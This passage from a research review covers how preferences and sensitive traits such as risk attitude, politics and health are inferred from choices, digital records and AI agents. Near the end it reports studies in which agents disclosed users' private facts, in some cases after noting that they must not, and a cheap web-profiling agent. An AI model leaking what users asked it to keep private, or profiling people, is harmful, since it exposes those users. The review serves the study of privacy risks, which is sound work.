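| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |

After seeing five choices, the ideal assistant could predict most of what a traveller would do, but most of the models learned little after the first choice. Gemma, a small model from Google, did no better with thirty rounds. The human participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers, improved but also fell far short of the ideal assistant.

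The models did poorly partly because they didn't use preferences well. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the ideal assistant's estimate of a traveller's preferences, its recommendations hardly improved. They also asked models to rate each preference from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly. A model can therefore have learned more about someone's preferences than its recommendations show.

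These are small or older models, and training improved them considerably. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. They trained a second copy on conversations with the ideal assistant, including its wrong guesses. After five rounds, the first copy was right 61% of the time and the second was right 76% of the time. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

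A model learns more from an ideal assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the correct answers. The ideal assistant always bases its guess on the evidence so far, which gives the model a rule it can learn. In the first round nobody could know what the traveller wants, so the correct answer teaches the model to be certain without grounds.

The skill also carried over to other products. The copy of Gemma trained on the ideal assistant's guesses about flights was right about hotels 66% of the time, up from 37% before training, and in a simulated shop with real products 73% of the time, up from 54%. A company could train a model on invented travellers and use it to infer the preferences of shoppers.

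The travellers know exactly what each flight offers, so they have nothing to hedge against. The test measures how well a model can learn a traveller's tradeoffs, such as between money and time, but not how well it can learn their attitude to risk.

### What the training changes inside a model

A model could match the ideal assistant's recommendations without estimating what the traveller wants. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The copy of Gemma trained on guesses matched the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers.

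Tsvilodub and colleagues first used probes, simple statistical tools for reading a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately in the copy trained on guesses. They found no such estimates in the untrained model.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the estimate, since finding one does not prove that it does. They altered the model's internal activity to insert a different belief, such as that the traveller strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise. On a measure that counts both cases equally, the copy trained on guesses scored 77%, while the copy trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the content of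 the inserted belief mattered.

The researchers also used the probes' estimates to calculate the best flight. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84% to 86% for the copy trained on guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the other copy, so that copy contained information about the traveller that its own recommendations did not reflect. People who see only a system's advice could therefore underestimate how much information it has about its users, and a company with access to the model's internal activity could extract more than the advice reveals.

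*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to copy a Bayesian teacher on several tasks, including film recommendation with eight hidden weights. The model writes down its estimate of each weight and a score for every film before it recommends one. A user or auditor could read such a list directly, but so could anyone else with access to the conversation.

### When the choosers are real people

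Simulated travellers always pick the flight they like best. Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets. All the assistants did worse with these people than with simulated travellers, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. Some participants may have chosen carelessly, and others may have described themselves inaccurately. An assistant would need to respond differently in each case.

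The untrained models did surprisingly well with these people before seeing any of their choices, but did not improve after seeing them. Most people want cheaper flights, so a model that predicts this preference will often be right. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* also notes that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Such predictions rely on what people have in common, so they fail for unusual customers. Among the simulated travellers, Gemma did worse the further someone's preferences were from its initial assumptions.

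The ideal assistant rules out any preferences that conflict with a choice, so one mistaken choice can make it discard the correct ones. When simulated travellers chose against their preferences between 10% and 60% of the time, the copy of Gemma trained on the ideal assistant's guesses outperformed that assistant. The trained models also outperformed the ideal assistant with the human participants.

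Choices between gambles are harder to predict than choices between flights. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2022) used 77,120 choices by 1,205 people, who each faced 64 pairs of gambles, such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $20. A small neural network given only the gambles predicted about 70% of the choices it had not seen. It predicted 73% when it could also learn a profile of each person from their other choices. A traditional behavioural model, which estimates each person's attitudes to gains, losses and payments to others, predicted 75%.

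Knowing the person therefore gave at most about one more correct prediction in twenty. The network's accuracy reached nearly 76% when Chen and colleagues gave it people's answers about which topics interested them, but this does not show that an interest in politics or sport reveals an attitude to risk. They split the data by choice rather than by person, so the same people appeared in training and testing. The network could have used each distinctive list of topics to identify someone whose gambles it had already seen.

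The behavioural model predicted almost as well as the best network, and its advantage is that an observer can interpret the four numbers it estimates for each person. But the test covered only gambles of the same kind, so it did not show whether those numbers would predict a person's decisions about insurance or a cough.

### Guessing from a description, and assuming too much reason

An assistant with no record of a new customer's choices might guess her attitude to risk from basic facts about her. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had taken part in lottery surveys. The models had to choose as each person would. Song and colleagues then estimated the average coefficient of relative risk aversion from the real and the simulated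 choices:

| City | Real participants | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o greatly overstated people's caution in every city. For example, a Sydney gamble with an even chance of 20 or 0.5 would be worth about 7.3 to someone with the real participants' average coefficient, but only 1.7 to someone with the average that GPT-4o produced. The newer o1-mini was closer in three cities, though it overstated people's willingness to take risks in Hong Kong. Writing the instructions in Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing made both models less accurate. The comparison used city averages, so even a correct result would not show that a model could tell residents of the same city apart.

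Other models overestimated how logically people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict choices in 9,831 gambling problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. A system that expected everyone to follow that rule would conclude that a customer who buys an overpriced warranty thinks her washing machine is about to break, when she may just dislike risk.

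In another test, Liu and colleagues gave models 47 choices among bundles of sweets and asked which choices were the strongest evidence that someone liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over a bundle of two others is stronger evidence than choosing it over one other. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking.

A model that agrees with human judges interprets behaviour as people do, but its interpretation may still be wrong, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, and that assumption is often false. The same doubt applies to Evans and colleagues' test with the vegetarian cafe.

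Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later models may represent people more realistically. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, their own answers in tests of preferences become more like human answers. However, a model that chooses as people do on average might still predict an individual's choices poorly.

### How everyday choices differ

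In all these tests, the choosers either knew the odds or faced no uncertainty about what they would get. Kim and colleagues' investors knew the coin was fair, and the participants in the gambling studies saw the percentages on the screen. The models therefore never had to distinguish people who were cautious from people who thought a bad outcome was likely, which is the main difficulty in interpreting insurance records.

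The simulated choosers also had fixed preferences and, in the main experiments, made no mistakes. A real traveller may want the cheapest flight for a holiday and the fastest one for a funeral. An assistant that does not know the purpose of each trip may average these preferences and recommend a flight that suits neither trip.

Real bookings usually involve more than four features. With five possible weights for each feature, four features give 625 combinations and eight give 390,625. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of features to eight, even the ideal assistant became less accurate, although the gap between it and the trained models grew only moderately. Real bookings also depend on facts that may be missing from the record. If a traveller's employer pays for her flights, an assistant that doesn't know this will conclude that she cares little about money.

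Kim and colleagues point out that a firm could run their test on a real client by hiding some of her past choices and checking whether a model's recommendations match them. This would require no theory of what she wants, but it would measure only how well the model predicts her choices, not whether it has found her preferences.

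## Predicting politics, health and risk-taking from digital records

The simulated investors and travellers in the previous section left clean records of their choices, including every option and its price. Shops, phone companies and websites usually hold messier records, such as shopping baskets, call logs, locations and posts. They can still predict a lot about people from these records without working out why people acted as they did. Attribute inference means predicting a personal characteristic, such as political party or health condition, from data that does not state it. It relies on correlations, so it usually starts with people whose characteristics the researcher already knows.

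### From labelled people to a prediction

Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*. Their labelled data came from Amazon customers in the United States who had shared their purchase histories and answered questions about their age, sex, race, health and habits. The researchers kept the 4,248 customers who had bought at least 50 different products.

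Next they turned each history into features, the facts a model uses to make its prediction. For each of 1,619 product categories, a customer got a 1 if she had ever bought something in it and a 0 if she had not, so one jar of pickles counted the same as fifty. For each characteristic, they then fitted a model to four fifths of the customers by searching for the pattern of ones and zeros that best separated, say, households with a smoker from the rest. They tested the model on the remaining fifth.

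The final test guards against coincidences. A program given data on 1,619 features for a few thousand people will always find some, such as a combination of garden hoses and birthday candles that only smokers happened to buy. These patterns rarely hold for new people.

Even when a model is tested on new people, they usually come from the same population as the people it was fitted on. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, found that phone records could help estimate people's wealth in both Afghanistan and Rwanda, but that a model fitted in one country did not work in the other. A good score therefore applies to people like those in the study, and a company that buys a ready-made model may have very different customers.

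### What the scores mean

Berke and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer with a trait than to a randomly chosen customer without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is different from the share of people the model classifies correctly. For example, if the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a model with an AUC of 0.8 can classify at most about 72% of people correctly.

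To act on a score, a company also needs a cutoff. The sensitivity of the resulting test is the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and the specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it leaves alone. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, and a company applies it to 1,000 people. If 5% of them have the trait, the results are:

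| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged people, or about 17%, have the trait. The test flags four fifths of the people with the trait, but it also flags a fifth of the people without it, who are a much larger group. Whether this matters depends on the use. The test would help a shop that sends coupons, because the shop could reach 40 of the 50 interested customers with 230 letters instead of 1,000. An employer who treated every flagged person as ill would be wrong about five times out of six.

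The table also shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The test classifies 800 people correctly, but a program that always answered "no" would classify 950 correctly.

Chance is usually too easy a baseline to beat. A better one is what an observer could guess from age, sex, income and place, which many companies already know. Suppose a condition affects 5% of younger customers and 20% of older ones, and the two groups are equally large. A model that identified only each customer's age group would reach an AUC of 0.67 for the condition without detecting anything about anyone's health. If a study reports 0.67 against a baseline of 0.5, its model may have detected only differences in how older and younger people shop.

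### Risk-taking

In *Riskalyzer*, Singh, Goyal and Wu (2018) tried to infer people's willingness to take risks from phone metadata, which includes whom someone calls and when, but not what they say. The project was part of a Rutgers field study that surveyed about 60 people on campus and collected their call logs, locations and other phone records for ten weeks in 2015.

Sixty people are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model classified 48 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 68% and 88%. People on one campus also tend to be close in age, so such a study provides little evidence about whether phone records predict much that age doesn't in the wider population. Researchers have used the same field study to look for signs of trust, altruism, cooperation, mental health and attitudes to privacy. Looking for more traits in one small group makes it more likely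 that some of the patterns they find are coincidences.

In a much larger study, *Models towards Risk Behavior Prediction and Analysis*, Adekunle, Riedl and Dumontier (2023) used official records to try to predict attitudes to risk. Dutch pension funds must now take account of their members' attitudes to risk, and surveying everyone is expensive. They surveyed Dutch workers, a large share of them self-employed, and linked the answers to 65 facts about each person in government registers, including age, sex, income, debts, savings and pension contributions. In total, 4,282 people completed both rounds of the survey.

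The researchers tried to predict two measures. One was the average number of times a person chose the safer of two lotteries in a list of ten such choices. The other was the person's own rating, from 0 to 10, of how willing they were to take risks.

They report a typical error of about 30% and say that this "can be loosely interpreted as approximately 70% accuracy." But they also tested a dummy model that ignored the registers and guessed the average for everyone:

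| | Lottery choices | Stated willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the dummy model | 29.2% | 40.1% |
| Average error of the model that explained most | 29.0% | 36.6% |
| Share of the differences between people that it explained (R²) | 1.4% | 12.6% |

By the same loose reading, the dummy model was also about 70% accurate for lottery choices. The registers added almost nothing. If scores follow bell curves, a model with an R² of 1.4% would correctly identify the more cautious of two people about 54% of the time. For stated willingness the figure is about 62%, a real but small improvement on chance. The difference fits the earlier finding that laboratory tasks measure people less reliably than questions do, although unreliability alone would not explain an R² as low as 1.4%.

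These results provide a baseline. The predictors included age, sex and income, so a study that predicts stated risk-taking from phone or purchase records has to do clearly better than 12.6% to show that those records improve the prediction.

One predictor in the registers, private pension saving, is itself a way to hedge against uncertainty. People who paid more into private pensions tended to say they were more willing to take risks, the reverse of what an observer might expect of careful savers. Self-employment may explain this. About two fifths of the participants with a recorded job type were self-employed. Such people often have no employer to pay into a pension for them, and they may well be more willing to take risks than average. If so, the correlation would help with prediction but could mislead an observer about why people save.

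Adekunle and colleagues consider the predictions too weak for choosing someone's investments but acceptable for recommending pension savings. The second use does not seem much safer, since a poor pension recommendation can also cost a person a lot of money.

Banks have better data, because they can see how a customer divides her money. *Understanding Customer Risk Adjustment in Commercial Banks*, an undated seminar abstract, describes a machine-learning measure of risk preference built from the customer records of a large commercial bank. In a field experiment, telemarketers who used the approach doubled their conversion rate, the share of calls that end in a sale. This suggests that the measure identified likely buyers, but it doesn't show that the measure captured their attitude to risk, because a score that tracked wealth or spare cash could also have improved sales.

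### Politics

A 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski and two colleagues made this kind of prediction famous. They analysed the Facebook "Likes" and profiles of more than 58,000 users. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, they could predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases." Berke and colleagues give that study's scores as AUCs, so the percentage is better understood as the share of pairs of users, one from each group, ranked correctly than as the share of individuals classified correctly. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43.

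Likes reveal more about politics than purchases do, because a Like is close to a public statement and many people like a politician's page. *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, a 2024 legal article, calls political alignment "a powerful predictor of consumer behavior" and cites marketing research on how liberals and conservatives differ in what they buy. The reverse inference, from purchases to politics, can be much weaker. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 4% of the first party's supporters own a certain truck, compared with 1% of the second's. An owner of that truck has an 80% chance of supporting the first party. But 97.5% of people don't own one, and for them the probability of supporting the first party falls only from 50% to about 49%. An observer therefore needs many such clues about each person.

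Language models can pick up small clues in ordinary writing without labelled examples for each new task. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess people's political side from individual texts and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Some of the texts came from Debate.org, where members argue about set topics, and were written by 3,511 people who described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. The rest came from Reddit, from about 1,000 users whose comments had won approval in a conservative forum and about 1,000 whose comments had won approval in a Democratic one.

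They scored the guesses with F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged people who have the trait), and averaged it over the two parties. The parties' groups were the same size, so random guessing would score 0.5, and the average is usually close to the share of people classified correctly.

| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on a non-political topic | 0.62 | 0.61 |
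| The person's non-political texts, keeping only the most confident guesses | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The same method with political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A single post reveals little about a person's politics, but a person's posts together reveal much more. On Reddit, the non-political posts were almost as informative as the political ones, and this held when Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter to remove texts with political content. GPT-4o's confidence was also a good guide to how reliable its guesses were. Its least confident guesses about single texts were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A campaign that needs to find some Republicans, and does not mind missing others, could act on only the confident guesses.

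Political leanings were easier to predict from some topics than others. On Debate.org, arguments about religion scored 0.74, nearly as high as arguments about politics, and those about science and health scored about 0.7. Sport, music, fashion and films were less informative. GPT-4o was also more confident about texts that mentioned names that have become associated with one political side, such as Taylor Swift or Tesla.

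The Reddit scores probably overstate what an observer could learn about an average person. Lee and colleagues chose users whose fellow partisans had upvoted them, and these users are likely more committed than most voters. The test also left out everyone who supports neither party. Some of the signal may be demographic, since someone who comments in a forum about a small town in Texas has revealed where she lives. The test compared GPT-4o with chance and older text classifiers, which are easier to beat than a guess from age, sex and place. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well infer more from the same posts.

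A person's moral outlook, such as how much weight she gives to loyalty or fairness, is closer to a value tradeoff than her party is. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviors* (2017) tried to predict moral outlook from the web browsing and phone use of 7,633 Americans, who had also filled in questionnaires about their values. The digital records predicted gender much better (AUC 0.90) than moral foundations, a standard set of moral concerns that includes loyalty and fairness (AUC 0.66). The questionnaires also measured only how people describe their values, which may differ from what they would give up for them.

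### Health conditions and health priorities

Berke and colleagues asked their Amazon customers about diabetes and about regular smoking, drinking and marijuana use. The questions covered the whole household and anyone who shared the account, so a woman who lived with a smoker counted as a smoker. To see how much this blurred the results, the researchers also scored the models separately on customers who lived alone and shared their account with nobody:

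| Attribute | AUC, all customers | AUC, customers who live and shop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Smoking | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Drinking | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Marijuana use | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The paper's abstract gives the higher figure for diabetes, but only 61 of the 898 customers who lived and shopped alone had the disease. The test used about a fifth of the sample, which would include roughly 12 people with diabetes. With so few cases, the true AUC could easily be 0.15 higher or lower.

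The main results also don't include a baseline that predicts diabetes from age alone, which is the most important comparison because diabetes becomes more common with age. Purchases predicted quite well whether a customer was 55 or older, so the diabetes model's score may partly reflect age. In the invented example above, a model that used only a customer's age group had an AUC higher than 0.61.

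Some purchases are direct evidence of a condition or habit. Customers who bought a sharps container, a box for used needles, had more than seven times the odds of reporting diabetes in the household, with their other purchases held equal. For a customer whose chance would otherwise be 12%, roughly the sample average, that purchase raises the estimated chance to about 50%. Buying rolling papers was associated with more than 30 times the odds of marijuana use. Anyone could have guessed these links without a model.

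Berke and colleagues regard their scores as lower bounds, because Amazon and data brokers have far more customers and can see exact products. Their data offer some support for this. They hid most of the product categories from the models and gradually restored them. Predictions of gender were already good with 15% of the categories, but predictions of diabetes were still improving when the models had all 1,619.

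None of this reveals how much a person prioritizes health. Two people with diabetes might differ greatly in how much inconvenience they would accept to avoid a later complication. How often each buys test strips might reflect that difference, though it would also depend on prescriptions and on who pays. Berke and colleagues recorded only whether a person had ever bought from a category, which leaves out purchase frequency, the part of the record most likely to show the difference.

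Phone records show the same pattern. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes earlier research in which call metadata alone identified a person with multiple sclerosis and a woman seeking an abortion. These are striking individual cases, so they don't show how often such guesses are right. The metadata also revealed what was happening to these people, but not how the woman had weighed her decision.

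*Identifying Substance Use and High-Risk Sexual Behavior* (2025) is the study that comes closest to predicting a health precaution. Its researchers wrote a phone app that recorded the messages, locations and app use of young people from sexual and gender minorities who have sex with men. They used these records to predict methamphetamine use, number of partners and sex without a condom. Using a condom is a hedged decision, but condom use was not among the outcomes that the models predicted best.

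Even a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour would not reveal their priorities. A man who takes a daily pill that protects him against HIV may skip condoms and still care as much about his health as a man who always uses them. The pill changes how much protection a condom adds, just as a more effective heart drug changed the point at which a patient should take it. A system could correctly predict that he would skip condoms but wrongly conclude that he was careless.

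### Profiles written by language models

The models in the Amazon and Dutch studies each needed data from thousands of labelled people and could predict only what they had been fitted to predict. A language model can guess many things about a person from a few sentences. In a well-known 2023 example from Robin Staab and colleagues, someone complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute, mentions the price of "34d" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can conclude that the writer is a woman in Melbourne, aged 45 to 50. Melbourne is known for hook turns, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990.

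Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, retell this example and go a step further. They built an AI agent that starts with a person's name and employer or university, searches the public web, reads what it finds, and uses each discovery to decide what to search for next. They tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and compared it with human investigators:

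| | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile by the Gemini version cost less than $3. At that price, profiling 100,000 people would cost less than $300,000, and none of them would need to install anything or answer a question. Gemini refused about 3% of the requests, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

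The researchers then repeated the test with 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, the agent combined geotagged posts from cafes and restaurants in two cities and worked out the person's weekly commute and the location of the family home. It also estimated their wealth from the restaurants' prices.

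A 93% share of correct facts measures something different from an AUC. It leaves out facts the agent missed, and it counts easy and hard facts equally. A profile with 89 correct facts about someone's publications and 7 wrong guesses about her beliefs would also score 93%. Most of the facts about the computer scientists concerned achievements, careers and online accounts. Academics also leave an unusually full public record, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

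A phone holds more private material than the public web. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app to test what an ordinary app could infer from the data its users agreed to share. The 465 people who installed it chose whether to share their calendar, contacts, current location and photos. The app uploaded at most ten photos per person, favouring screenshots and pictures from folders with names such as "private" or "secret." It assumed that users lived where most of their pictures were taken. Language models on the researchers' own servers, including Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, then guessed at sensitive characteristics and explained each guess.

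Radway and colleagues report that the system could often make accurate and invasive inferences about participants and people they knew. Contact lists revealed more than their owners might expect, because people often save a name with a note of where they met, such as a dating app. Seeing the results significantly changed how willing participants said they were to share such data in future. The researchers think real data brokers could make more invasive inferences, since they would use more than ten photos.

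Here the participants judged the accuracy of the guesses, which is a weakness because a broad guess, such as "she values her family", will seem right to nearly everybody. The fairest comparison would be with guesses written for another person of the same age and sex.

Research on such inferences is still scarce. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous ten years. Fewer than 8% dealt with inferring people's attributes, collecting scattered facts about them, or leaks through AI agents, which can include a person's own assistant. Most of the rest concerned what models memorise from training data or how to protect data with cryptography.

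### How much of this concerns hedged decisions

Very little of this evidence comes from hedged decisions. Lee and colleagues used opinions and turns of phrase, and Chen and colleagues mainly used public biographies. The Amazon histories may include precautions such as home tests or smoke alarms, but the models treated these like any other purchase. The histories didn't show what else a customer had considered or how likely she thought a fire was.

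The exceptions mostly concern money. The Dutch registers recorded private pension contributions, and the bank's measure was based on how customers saved and invested. In both cases the researchers looked for patterns associated with caution. Neither project shows that a model recovered the rate at which someone would trade a higher return for safety.

No study appears to have tested whether how people hedge everyday risks reveals their politics. A researcher could take people whose party is known, record their insurance deductibles, warranties, sick days and savings, and measure how much these choices improve a prediction already based on age, sex, income and where they live. The improvement might be close to zero, because insurance choices are only a weak guide even to how the same person invests, and party is less closely related to insurance than investing is.

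No study appears to have inferred health priorities from everyday digital records. In the work on cervical screening and liver transplants described earlier, researchers inferred how people weigh one harm against another, but they started from medical decisions whose risks they could estimate, and a shopping history contains no such risks.

Adekunle and colleagues mention a study of the pandemic which found that people's precautions against infection were related both to their general attitude to risk and to how dangerous they thought the virus was. Perceived danger was related to more of the precautions. Staying at home could therefore reflect worry about the virus as well as a cautious nature.

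## What AI agents reveal about the people they act for

When an AI assistant books a restaurant or orders from a shop for its user, the business sees a choice that depends on the information the assistant has about her. An outsider may therefore learn about her without reading anything she wrote or accessing the assistant's stored data.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, study how an agent's behaviour can reveal its user model. A user model is the information about a person that a personalised AI system keeps and uses to guide its later actions. It may be a set of saved remarks, a written profile or a list of numbers that nobody can read. Many systems condense a user's past conversations into such a model because processing long histories takes a lot of computation. An intruder cannot extract a user's exact words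 from a summary that leaves them out, so people often regard condensing as good for privacy. But the summary still has to keep whatever makes the assistant useful, and that information affects what the assistant does.

Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, call this behavioural leakage. They distinguish it from passing on data directly, as when a shopping agent sends a user's home address to a tool that doesn't need it. A filter can look for an address in an outgoing message, but filtering an agent's choices is much harder because the agent has to make choices to do its job.

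### One vegetarian meal and several

Li and colleagues give the example of a coworker who asks a woman's AI assistant to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and gets only vegetarian suggestions. The woman may be a vegetarian, but she may also just like one of those restaurants, the neighbourhood may have few others, or the assistant may make the same suggestions to everyone. Asking again would help only a little, because whatever caused the first answer would probably cause the second.

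If the colleague then asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet, and it orders vegetarian food, a vegetarian diet would explain all of the assistant's choices, while a favourite restaurant or an unusual neighbourhood no longer would. An order full of meat would be evidence against a vegetarian diet, unless the colleague had asked for meat. In that case, the order would reveal nothing about the person the assistant acts for.

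The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of users are vegetarians, and the assistant makes a vegetarian choice 95% of the time for them and 20% of the time for everyone else. After one vegetarian choice, the chance that the user is a vegetarian is only 20%. After two it is 54%, and after three it is 85%. This assumes the tasks differ enough that one vegetarian choice for a non-vegetarian doesn't make another more likely. If one unusual neighbourhood explained all three choices, the chance would still be about 20%.

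Even someone who correctly concluded from the orders that she avoids meat could not tell from them whether she does so out of concern for animals, for religious reasons or to protect her heart.

### How much an outsider can recover

To test this kind of inference, Li and colleagues connected a language model to three memory systems and used tasks from four existing test collections, almost 49,000 cases in all. A program made ordinary requests and drew conclusions about each user from only the assistant's answers and visible actions. The researchers compared these conclusions with the facts the assistant held about the user, using F1, the measure from the political tests in the previous section. The program scored 0.62, and the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.10.

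The assistant's first answer was almost useless by itself, scoring 0.003 in a smaller comparison. Most of the improvement came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. The full program scored 0.65 in that comparison, but only 0.28 when it used a fixed list of about as many requests. A chatbot that adapts its questions to find the office worker's switching point has the same advantage.

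The researchers also tried the program on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users. It scored 0.50 with at most three requests, compared with 0.18 for the best earlier method. The test covered only 20 facts per service, all of which the researchers had already confirmed the service remembered, so it doesn't show what share of a real user's stored information would leak. About half of the program's conclusions were wrong.

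On Amazon's service, one earlier method predicted the assistant's choices almost as well as the new program did, but the new program scored two and a half times as high at identifying the fact behind the choice.

Li and colleagues then tested three kinds of protection. Two of them screened each answer before the assistant released it. After 16 follow-up requests, the program still recovered about 65% as much with one screen, and 90% with the other, as it had without protection, because answers that look harmless separately can be revealing together. The third protection compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made if it knew nothing about the user, and withheld choices once the differences had revealed too much. This cut the program's average score to 0.19 but made the assistant less useful. On a multiple-choice test of personalised advice, the assistant scored 0.48 with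 this protection and 0.66 or 0.68 with the weaker ones.

No setting of the third protection both stopped the leak and kept the assistant's full performance. It is hard to see how one could, since a vegetarian wants her assistant to order vegetarian food, and the order itself reveals her diet. Salha-Galvan and Xu argue that auditors should measure privacy and usefulness together for this reason. On a test of privacy alone, an assistant that knew nothing about anybody would score perfectly, though it would be no help as a personal assistant.

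### Agents that resemble their owners

The users in those tests were mostly invented. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied real people whose agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Owners verify their agents through their Twitter accounts, which let the researchers match 10,659 agents to their owners. They compared each agent's posts from the network's first week with up to ten of its owner's recent tweets, on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style.

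On 37 of the 43 features, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain. The correlations were small, with a median of about 0.07. The highest was 0.17, for the use of capital letters, with talk of cryptocurrency almost as high. Values carried over less, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.05 for moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness, and 0.06 for position on the political left or right. If the political scores followed bell curves, someone guessing from two agents' posts which owner was further to the right would be correct about 52% of the time. The correlation was 0.68 among pairs in which both owner and agent took a clear political position, but there were only 29 such pairs.

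Ten tweets are also a poor record of a person, so the true resemblance may be stronger. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which even the same person's writing style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15.

Luo and colleagues think the resemblance more likely comes from agents picking up their owners' habits through everyday work than from owners telling them how to behave. About half of the agents had no public description, and 33 of the 37 correlations persisted among them. But the researchers could not see the owners' private instructions, so the explanation remains uncertain. The tweets also run up to 7 February, after the agents had begun posting, so some owners may have been tweeting about what their agents did.

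The agents also revealed facts outright. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of them had published at least one sensitive fact about their owner that was not in the agent's public description:

| Subject | Share of agents that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 27.3% |
| Location | 12.1% |
| Family and other relationships | 6.1% |
| Daily routines and habits | 4.6% |
| Finances | 4.0% |
| Health | 1.0% |

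"Sensitive" is a broad term here, since it covers a post about helping an owner with Android development. Other posts were much more serious, such as one in which an agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. A language model flagged the posts, and 12% of the flags in a sample the researchers checked were wrong. They excluded flags the model was less sure of, although more than half of those they checked were right, so misclassification probably hasn't inflated the total much. It is less certain whether the facts were true and whether the owners minded, because an agent can invent a detail and an owner can approve of a post.

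Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to disclose something. An agent one standard deviation above average in resemblance was 1.3 percentage points more likely to do so.

### What browsing gives away

An agent can also reveal a fact by clicking on a link. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, tested this in September with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In one of their 20 scenarios, a user asks an agent to look up her role in her trade union's membership list and then register her for a community event, and tells it not to give websites her personal details. The event's website lets people register through the union or without any organisation, and both ways work equally well. Agents that had read a user's affiliation still registered through the matching organisation in 90% of sessions, revealing that affiliation to the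 event's website.

Across all the scenarios, agents that had learned a private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the same options only 1.2% of the time when they had learned a different fact, so a general preference for those options cannot explain the result. In 18% of the sessions, the agent had written in its notes that it must not share the fact, but it still revealed the fact in 57% of those sessions.

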